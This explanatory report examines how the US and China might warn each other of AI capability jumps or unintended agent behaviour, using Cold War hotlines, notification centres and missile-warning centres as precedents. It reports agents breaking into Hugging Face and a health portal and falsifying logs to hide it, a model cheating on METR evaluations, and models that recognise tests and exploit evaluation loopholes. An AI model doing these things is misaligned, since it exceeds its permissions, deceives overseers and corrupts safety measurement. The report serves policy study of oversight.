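# Joint monitoring centres and early warning of AI capability jumps between rival states

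## What a shared AI warning system would have to do

Rival states have long warned each other about events that either might misread, such as missile tests or military accidents. A shared AI warning system would extend that practice to cases where an AI system suddenly becomes much more capable or does something its developer never intended. One state would notify the other, or both would observe the event themselves, so that neither government mistook it for an attack or a bid for dominance. In practice, the discussion concerns the United States and China, which lead AI development, and the companies there that build frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time).

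The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official texts from both sides reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the channel as work in progress, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). No jointly run technical centre for monitoring AI is publicly known.

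### Two different events

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger or faster than the preceding trend on a stated measure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, recorded an example in 2026. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that the best models can finish with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives estimated doubling times for that length of eight months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

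Unintended model behaviour is when an AI system does something that its developer or operator did not authorise and that nobody ordered. One reported case from the same year involved agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out actions by themselves. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and then tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Unintended behaviour is a wider term than "loss of control", which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous general-purpose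 AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that opens one file without permission has shown unintended behaviour, but hardly anyone would call that a loss of control.

The two kinds of event are quite different for a warning system, although both are sudden and involve frontier models. A capability jump is a change in what is possible, and it may stay inside a laboratory. It can even happen without a product launch that outsiders would notice. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. The state where the jump happens holds nearly all the evidence and has a reason to keep quiet, since a warning would show a competitor how far ahead it is.

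By the time a developer notices its agent's unintended behaviour, the effects may already have reached another country. The evidence is then split between the two countries, because the developer can see what its agent did on the way out and the victim can see the damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that in some incidents no single actor sees both. A warning about an escaped agent therefore has to arrive quickly and is partly a request for information, whereas a government can largely choose when to disclose a capability jump. The two events can also coincide, since a break-in by an agent may be the first sign outside the laboratory that the model was capable of one.

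### Three paths to a crisis

An AI agent could escape from a test in the United States and shut down a hospital in China. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that he expects the new channel to deal with accidents of roughly this kind. The hospital's engineers would see an intrusion from American servers, but the intrusion itself might not show whether anyone had ordered it. This is the first path, in which a government mistakes an accident for a state attack. In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan want leaders to be able to clarify whether an apparent signal "reflects official policy, machine error, or malicious manipulation". They are concerned with AI in national security settings, where a model could give officials a false assessment of the adversary's intentions, or a third party could misuse an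 autonomous cyber tool. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says the danger of miscalculation is highest in a crisis where officials face huge streams of AI-generated data and must decide under pressure.

On the second path, a state learns or suspects that its rival's AI has pulled far ahead, and fears that the balance of power is about to shift. This involves no accident and perhaps no misunderstanding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains why AI might produce this fear more readily than other technologies. A lead in AI can speed up progress in other fields and in AI itself, so a small advantage could grow quickly and might eventually undermine even nuclear deterrents. A state that expects this has a reason to act before its rival's feedback loop starts, or to take risks to start its own. The extreme response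 is a preventive attack, made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. States have started preventive wars for such reasons, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, chiefly that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

Honest information can have opposite effects on the two paths. If an accident looks like an attack, the truth should calm the victim, provided the victim believes it, but if a rival fears being overtaken, an honest report of a capability jump might confirm that fear.

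The third path requires no hostility. A failure spreads through networks in several countries before anyone can explain it, and governments that would gladly cooperate have no procedure for doing so. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites work by Chatham House, a London policy institute, on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID. In all three, governments and firms built their response networks during the crisis. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) finds a similar gap in the AI agent incidents of 2026. The laboratories, cloud providers and regulators involved in such an incident share no definition of a reportable incident, no rule for preserving the evidence and no terms on which outsiders may examine it. The paper recommends a practice from emergency medicine and disaster response, in which independent responders agree on a standard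 procedure in advance. Israeli and Jordanian responders once wrote one together, alongside a simulated earthquake. That is encouraging, but neither side had reason to suspect the other of causing the earthquake, as rival states might after an AI failure.

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely any of these paths is. Brookings notes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. Analysts can instead count the foreseeable scenarios or estimate how soon each military system will be ready for use, but some scenarios can't be foreseen and the timing is a guess. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, complained in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that analysts still lack concrete accounts of how a mistake by an AI system might start or prolong a war. The case for a warning system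 therefore rests on the paths being plausible and the potential damage being large, which is a weaker basis than a record of near misses would be.

### What the receiver gets

People call almost any link between rival governments a "hotline," but the designs differ a good deal. The most useful way to sort them is by what the receiving government gets.

| Arrangement | What the receiving state gets | What it can check for itself |
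|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A message from leaders or officials, in their own words | Nothing in the message |
| Notification centre | A message in an agreed format about an agreed event, at any hour | Whether the message is complete and on time |
| Joint monitoring centre | The same screen that the other state's staff see, at the same moment | How the other staff read the data, and whether the data fit their account |
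| Shared sensor network | The same raw readings that every party gets, whoever's territory the instruments stand on | The readings and any conclusion drawn from them |

In the escaped-agent example, an American official could use a hotline to say that a company's software had escaped and that nobody had ordered it to enter Chinese networks. A notification centre, an office in each capital staffed around the clock, would send a form giving the time of the escape, the model involved, the addresses it contacted and the steps under way to stop it. In a joint monitoring centre, officers of both countries would sit in one place and watch the same feed of the agent's activity. A shared sensor network would go further and send readings directly from the data centre to both governments, without an official selecting them first.

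Each of these gives the receiver more information than the one before, and requires the sender to expose more. The most elaborate one is not always the best choice, because a state cannot apologise or promise compensation by sending raw data. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident touched nuclear command-and-control systems, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A hotline is the natural instrument for that.

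The most concrete proposals for the United States and China so far are fairly modest. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue to settle notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. It would be modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces hold regular talks about safety at sea. Its first listed function is to set shared definitions, since neither country can fill in an agreed form until both agree what counts as an incident. The trigger is the condition that obliges a state to send a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. No comparably simple trigger is obvious for a capability jump.

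### Warning, verification and limits

Early warning is notice of an event in time for the receiver to choose a response. Verification is checking whether a state's declaration is true. A government can have one without the other. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes the exercises that China held around Taiwan in May 2024. Taiwan reported the air and naval activity, and the region's governments were watching for escalation. They had warning but could not tell whether the exercises were political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. Verification would have helped only partly, because counting the ships more exactly would not have shown what they were for. Similarly, a state might confirm that a rival's AI model had improved and still not know what the rival meant to do with it.

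Limits on AI development are a further step. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a far-reaching draft treaty, one early stage consists of secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, meant to reduce the risk that a government misreads rapid AI developments as signs of imminent aggression. The ban on AI training above a set threshold and the checks on chips come later. Cold War diplomacy also separated arms control from confidence-building measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that confidence-building measures aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed reductions.

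The separation matters in practice because limits are not on offer. VOA reported that President Trump has declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. A warning arrangement does not require either country to slow down, but without verification, the receiver must decide how far to trust the sender.

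### Why AI is harder to watch than missiles

Private companies are the first to hold evidence of a jump in AI capability, whereas missiles belong to governments and satellites can detect the heat of a launch. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own monitoring and on pre-release evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), with only limited checks by independent testers. Triolo thinks Washington and Beijing would each need domestic reporting rules before the channel could work, because a government cannot pass on what its companies have not reported.

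Some US states have such rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that California's law requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York's sets a 72-hour limit for safety incidents. But Gomez and colleagues show that most triggers in California's law and the European Union's AI Act depend on confirmed harm. A company that waited for confirmed harm would be of little use to an early-warning system. In California, for example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as a critical incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. By contrast, the international health rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

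Software also produces nothing like the launch plume that satellites can detect from a missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts nuclear weapons, which require heavy infrastructure to make and maintain, with AI advances, which come from small laboratories and computing clusters. This somewhat overstates the difference, since the largest data centres are conspicuous, but a satellite image of one does not show what model is running inside or how good it is.

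Even if a rival could see the test results, the measures themselves are in dispute, partly for mathematical reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a score z that rises smoothly with a model's scale s, say z = a log s + b, and a test that records only whether z exceeds a pass mark τ. The test result jumps from 0 to 1 when z passes τ, although z itself rises without a break. A foreign government that saw only passes and fails would think it had witnessed a capability jump, while the developer, with the full scores, would see steady progress.

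Observers can also underestimate a new model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how this happened with Mythos Preview. Models were already scoring close to the maximum on many of the tests observers used, so even a much better model could not score much higher. Some observers had also tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability.

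Even specialists with good access to a model can fail to reach a reliable estimate of what it can do. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, but the model had cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. If two states had agreed to warn each other once a model passed 100 hours, they could have disagreed about whether a warning was due.

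A jump in the general pace of progress is also hard to detect without delay. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses simulated data to test whether a statistical model can detect a doubling in the rate of improvement. The method fits a line with one bend to the scores of successive AI models. It can only find the bend once there are scores from after the change, and by then some of the warning time has passed.

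The developer may also not know that its model has a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries including China, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A reporting rule or treaty cannot make a company report a capability that its own tests have missed.

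## Hotlines and notification centres, from 1963 to today

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to set up a hotline for emergencies. In 1987 they added a pair of notification centres, which exchange routine reports about missiles and other weapons. The centres still relayed notices of missile launches in 2026, after the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired. The United States and China have emergency lines and regular naval talks, but no comparable centres.

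### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, urgent messages to Moscow could depend on a telegraph runner. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, remembered praying that the runner would go straight to the Western Union office and not "stop to chat on the way with some girl" (quoted in Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

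Both governments had proposed a better connection before the crisis. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, says that both put it in their draft treaties on general disarmament and that Moscow would not separate it from the rest of its programme. In December 1962 the United States suggested measures that the two sides could adopt one at a time. They signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped that broader measures would follow. The hotline did not require either side to give up a weapon, which probably helped them agree so quickly once it was separate from the disarmament treaties.

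The American paper of December 1962 proposed to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, so that other business would not make it less effective. It also said there was no need to list every situation in which a leader might use the line. The hotline therefore has no set conditions for its use, and each leader decides when a message is worth sending.

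Under the memorandum, each government had to keep the link running on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The link carried text, and the annex, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding … Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, provided for a wire telegraph circuit with a radio circuit in reserve. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the two governments gave each other telegraph machines so that each could print the other's alphabet. Text has some advantages over a telephone call between leaders who do not share a language, because the receiving side can use its own translators, keep an exact record and consult before it replies. The exchange is slower, however, because neither side can ask a follow-up question immediately.

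The annex also required each government to prepare the encryption tapes for its own messages and give copies to the other's embassy, so the receiver could be fairly sure who had sent a message. This authenticated a government rather than an instrument, and it did not help the receiver decide whether the message was true.

The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 to prevent Moscow from misunderstanding the movements of American ships in the Mediterranean. An opponent may be able to see where a fleet is going but not why, and a message at least gives a stated reason. Leaders used the line again in the war of 1973 and, according to Ruhl, over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The line gained two satellite circuits in 1978, and fax machines added in 1986 let leaders send maps and charts.

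FAS may well be right to conclude that the line "proved its worth", but there is little public evidence for this. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages remain classified and that nobody can rerun the same crisis without a hotline.

### Lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China opened a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. Ruhl describes a reported success for the defence link in 2020. American officials had learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack that October, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

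If the account is accurate, Milley's call shows that a voice line can let an official personally address a specific fear before it leads to anything worse. But a general planning a surprise attack would have had every reason to make the same promise, so the Chinese side had to judge it by what they knew of Milley and what they could see of American forces.

A hotline is useless if nobody answers it, and Ruhl writes that China has a history of ignoring crisis channels, including during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that the United States accused of spying. He sees this as a reason to do more work on hotlines, because Washington and Moscow had to build the habit of using theirs. He may be right, but the Cuban missile crisis frightened both American and Soviet leaders, and today's American and Chinese leaders have not been through a similar scare together.

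Chinese officials put more emphasis on the conduct that makes an emergency call necessary. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite a Chinese paper of August 2023 that puts crisis prevention ahead of crisis control and condemns countries that provoke crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. The Chinese navy made a similar point after talks with the American military in May 2026. According to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), it agreed that communication helps to avoid miscalculation but objected to "close-in reconnaissance" of China. A government that wants surveillance flights near its coast to stop may see little benefit in a hotline that makes them safer for the other side.

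Gottemoeller and Zhukov also suggest an organisational reason. They describe the Chinese government as unused to routine communications that superiors do not constantly oversee. An officer who needs permission to answer a call will tend to answer late, whatever his government's policy.

China is not averse to notifications in general, since it has an agreement with Russia to exchange notices of missile launches. It also exchanges military data with Russia and three Central Asian states under border agreements of 1996 and 1997, the later of which provides for four inspections a year. China is much less forthcoming with the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) cites reports that China gave Washington little advance notice of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026. An American proposal for launch notices among the five recognised nuclear powers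 had not won consensus by May.

The most regular US-China contact on military accidents takes place in meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998. *The United States lndo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (Heraldez, 2025) describes the forum as discussions between operators about unsafe and unprofessional encounters. The agreement was three years old when a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001. Such talks can improve the rules for the next encounter, but they are poorly suited to the first hours after a collision.

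Political disputes can also stop these meetings. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says the meetings ceased in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024. For about twenty months, the two militaries went without their forum for preventing accidents, while relations were bad and accidents were presumably more dangerous.

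The 2026 meetings went ahead as planned. Officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. Global Times (2026) reported that in Shanghai they reviewed how the two countries had applied their rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters over the previous year and chose topics for 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two militaries have more contact than they had in 2023, but they still have no notification centres.

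### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The idea of such centres came from two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, whose working group proposed in 1983 that American and Soviet centres keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the senators also wanted the centres to help manage crises and serve as a forum on nuclear doctrine. The two governments agreed to a narrower role. CIA reports from the negotiations show that the American delegation proposed several roles and the Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear one, although some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for the outcome.

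The governments signed the agreement on 15 September 1987 and opened the centres on 1 April 1988. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement … on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* states that they have no crisis-management role and do not replace the hotline. They mainly carry the notices that other agreements require.

The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. A Time reporter who visited the American centre in 2023 found a handful of officers in a windowless room on the fifth floor. Time reported that the centre had two back-up sites and was connected to Russia by satellite and undersea cable. The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes three eight-hour shifts a day, with a qualified Russian speaker always on duty, as the treaties require.

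A 1988 agreement, reprinted in Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009), requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. It remains valid for four days, so the sender needn't send another if bad weather briefly delays the launch.

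The negotiators limited what a notice would reveal. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine hidden. The sender also chooses the size of the impact area. The receiver learns enough to recognise the launch as the announced test, but very little about the weapon. This is a useful model for AI, where developers and governments also have secrets to protect, but it only works for events that can be described on a short form.

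A Russian notice then passes through the following steps:

1. The operators in Moscow and Washington coordinate the transmission on a text line of their own, called an orderwire. They can settle beforehand that a message is coming, and a printer records what they write.
2. Moscow sends the notice in Russian, in a format that both sides have agreed.
3. If the matter is urgent, an American watch officer telephones the relevant military and intelligence agencies before preparing a written version.
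4. The officer translates the notice and distributes it. The fixed wording makes this easier, and a computer can translate some notices automatically.

American notices go the other way, in English. A government agency drafts the text, watch officers check it against the format and the treaty, other staff review it, and the centre transmits it within the required time. No step requires a minister's decision. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as in effect "preauthorized", because the governments agreed to send them when they signed the treaty.

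The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. It later took on other treaties and partners, and by 2023 it served more than 50 countries. Figures that its director gave to Gottemoeller and Zhukov add up to about 6,600 notifications in 2019 and 5,000 in 2022, counting both directions.

| Agreement | Notifications in 2019 | Notifications in 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
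| New START (American and Russian nuclear forces) | 2,368 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document (military activity in Europe) | 1,918 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1,024 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1,004 | none listed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 171 | 199 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile launches) | 44 | 180 |

The 1987 agreement also allows either side to send messages through the centres that no treaty requires, as a gesture of goodwill. On 11 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. Russia might have noticed and misread the change. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the centre: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

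A government might want to send much the same message about an escaped AI agent, but the circumstances in 2001 were unusually favourable. The whole world knew about the September 11 attacks, so Moscow had an obvious reason to believe the explanation. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush with an offer of help. An AI accident inside a company's network would have no such public proof.

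### The cyber extension

In 2013 the United States and Russia began exchanging notices about cyber incidents through the centres. This is the part of the system closest to AI, because cyber incidents also involve software, can be hard to trace and may cause damage across borders.

The two governments have used it very little. The director's figures show 26 cyber messages from 2017 to 2022, including those with the other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a 57-state security body. Under New START alone, the centre handled more than 2,000 messages in most of those years. The OSCE arrangement, which includes information about who was responsible for an attack, was first used in 2020, over the SolarWinds break-in. In December 2024, the centre still listed international cyber incidents among its subjects, according to *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk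 Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024).

A likely reason for the low count is that governments rarely want to report cyber incidents. A state that carried out an attack will not announce it, and a victim may not want to reveal what it has detected. A low count would not be a sign of failure if there had been few incidents to report, but there were many serious ones in those years. Governments have more reason to give notice of a missile test, because they have planned it, know that the other side will see it and gain from having it recognised as a test. An AI incident channel would have the same difficulties as the cyber notices unless the two governments found AI events that both had some reason to report.

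### After New START

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and required the two countries to share information about them regularly. They kept sharing it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The American centre received 891 New START notices that year and sent 1,182, in line with earlier years. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices until June, hoping Russia would return, and then stopped.

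American officials told Time in 2023 that Russian notifications would probably fall below 10% of their 2019 level. Gottemoeller told the magazine that Washington has other ways of watching Russian nuclear forces, but she had no doubt that it had lost something. William Alberque, an arms control specialist, feared that the resulting uncertainty could encourage an arms race.

Launch notices continued, however, and the line remained staffed. In 2023 the two centres were still exchanging test messages every two hours. In November 2024 Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Moscow had no obligation to announce the launch, because the Oreshnik has an intermediate range and the 1988 agreement covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. It still gave 30 minutes' warning through its centre, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in TASS's *Kremlin clarifies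 notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. The Kyiv Independent quoted a Pentagon spokeswoman confirming that the warning had come through "nuclear risk reduction channels". Although the United States was arming Ukraine, Moscow presumably warned it so that Washington would not mistake the missile for something worse.

New START expired in February 2026. In May, Russia tested its Sarmat intercontinental missile, and Peskov answered "of course" when asked whether Moscow had notified other countries, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. *Kremlin hails Sarmat missile test as 'important event' for Russian security* (Teslova, 2026) adds that he knew of no official American reaction the next day, which is a good result for a launch notice. In August, the Russian foreign ministry dismissed an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for at least 24 hours' notice of missile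 and space launches. The ministry considered the appeal irrelevant to Russia because, it maintained, Russia sends the United States such notices on a mutual basis, the state broadcaster RT reported.

These are mostly Russian statements about Russian conduct, but the Congressional Research Service similarly reported in November 2026 that Russian officials had reaffirmed their commitment to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication. According to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*, the two militaries have also kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine and agreed in February to resume high-level talks.

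The launch notices have a legal advantage over the notifications lost with New START. The 1987 and 1988 agreements between Washington and Moscow are separate documents of unlimited duration, and either side must give 12 months' written notice to end them. They therefore remained in force when New START was suspended and later expired. Launch notices also give away little, because the other side would probably see the test anyway, whereas New START notices gave a hostile government information about the state of Russia's nuclear forces.

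### Why routine messages matter

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket that triggered an alert in the Russian early-warning system. They had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached them if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian centre. That is hard to prove, but the case shows that an accurate, timely warning can still fail to reach the people who need it within the receiving government.

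Routine traffic continually tests this last stretch. Daily use reveals broken equipment, translation errors and agencies that have dropped off the distribution list, which might otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency. Operators can send test messages on any line, but those messages do not have to pass through several ministries to reach an official who needs them.

Regular messages also make an unusual one stand out. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that the system would immediately flag a special crisis message, which would set off urgent communication inside the receiving government. Because routine notices need no new approval, they can continue when leaders are not speaking to each other. This may be the main appeal of notification centres for Washington and Beijing, whose political contacts have often broken down. According to Time, the American centre was experimenting with machine translation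 in 2023, partly to prepare for a possible line to China.

In 1962, Americans worried that too much traffic would weaken an emergency line. The worry had some merit, because a leader could miss an important message among thousands of routine ones. Washington and Moscow avoided this by reserving the hotline for their leaders and sending routine messages through the notification centres.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres have worked well, though Gottemoeller is not a neutral judge, since she is a former under secretary of state for arms control. They concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have reduced the risk of war, and that the number of messages does not by itself measure that risk. They write that what counts is who reads the messages and how they react. The centres were never meant to stop deliberate nuclear threats, and they have not stopped those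 made during the war in Ukraine.

Neither the hotline nor the centres let the receiver check whether a message is true. If a notice describes the warhead as a dummy, the watch officer has to trust it. This is tolerable for missile launches because the United States and Russia can each detect them independently. Each can see whether a missile rises from the announced area on the announced day, and whether the other has broken its promise by launching without notice.

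If no notice has arrived on the line and no sensor has detected a missile launch, there has probably been no launch. A government could infer much less from silence about a rival's AI. It could receive test messages every two hours for a year and still not know whether no capability jump had occurred, the developer had failed to notice one, or someone had decided not to report it.

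## Two jointly staffed centres for missile warning

American and Russian officers ran a joint missile-warning centre in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year 2000. In June 2000 their governments agreed to set up a permanent one in Moscow, but it never opened. Both were meant to stop a false alarm from leading to a nuclear launch. They are the closest precedents for a joint AI monitoring centre because each was designed to have officers of two rival states watch the same warnings in one room.

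### The false alarms

In the American warning system, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and minutes later ground radars track the missile itself. Officers can use either one to check an ambiguous reading from the other, according to Hart and Goldwater's report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

They needed this check on 9 November 1979, when screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from software that simulated an attack and had somehow entered the live system. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without him on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that officers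 looked at the raw satellite data, checked with the radar stations and found no attack. This took them eight minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD's commander later reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault (Hartinger, 1980).

On 3 June 1980 a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed two missiles coming from submarines and then 200. Within two minutes the command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. About ten minutes later false data reached the Pentagon as well, and a screen there soon showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the episode to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

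NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command posts with messages that normally gave the number of attacking missiles as zero. A faulty circuit was replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Hart and Goldwater found that the officers had three reasons to doubt the screens: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different attacks. The officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Even so, Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 33 minutes after the first false reading, and a Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. The fault returned on 6 June, while technicians were trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

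During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 missiles were on the way. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to June 1980. By Brzezinski's account, he was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang back to say the alarm was false.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that one State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces go on alert and respond by putting their own on alert, a Pentagon official could not assure them that this would not happen. A computer error in one country could therefore cause a real alert in the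 other, and the two militaries had no shared place where one could explain why its aircraft were taking off.

The Soviet Union had false alarms too. On 26 September 1983, its new warning satellites reported five missiles from the United States, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. A computer had raised the alarm, but operators saw no missiles in the satellite's picture. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false. Petrov reasoned that an American attack would involve far more missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar showed no missiles either, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. Sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had caused the alarm.

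In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up the Norwegian research rocket whose advance notice had gone astray in Moscow. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of what followed. Several hold that the Russians saw within minutes that the rocket was no threat, and an officer at the warning station recalled that it was heading towards Spitsbergen. But Joseph Cirincione, an American expert on nuclear weapons, wrote in 2013 that he believed senior officers had advised President Yeltsin to launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig finds it more likely that someone demonstrated it to him afterwards. A Russian news agency wrongly reported that Russia had shot down a missile. Radar had shown where the rocket was going but not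 why it had been launched, and hours after the agency's story had collapsed, defence ministry sources were still saying it was "too soon to tell" whether the launch had been a test of Russia's radar (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

Podvig thinks that popular accounts exaggerate the danger of both Soviet and Russian alarms. Soviet leaders did not plan to fire on a warning alone. After a warning, they could unlock the system that carried launch orders, but they would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving one. Hart and Goldwater also denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that American officers might have been more nervous and launched their bombers if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Both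 views can be right, because the officers judged well each time but did so in peacetime and with a second source of information.

### New Year in Colorado

Older computers stored the year as two digits, and many people feared they would fail when 99 became 00. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Washington Times (1999) that the date change made a false signal in a warning system more likely, although he expected the systems to fail safely. The Pentagon saw no chance of a deadly mistake but still worked hard to reassure the Russians. On 13 September 1999 the American and Russian defence ministers, William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev, signed an agreement to open a Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability (Kozaryn, 1999, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*).

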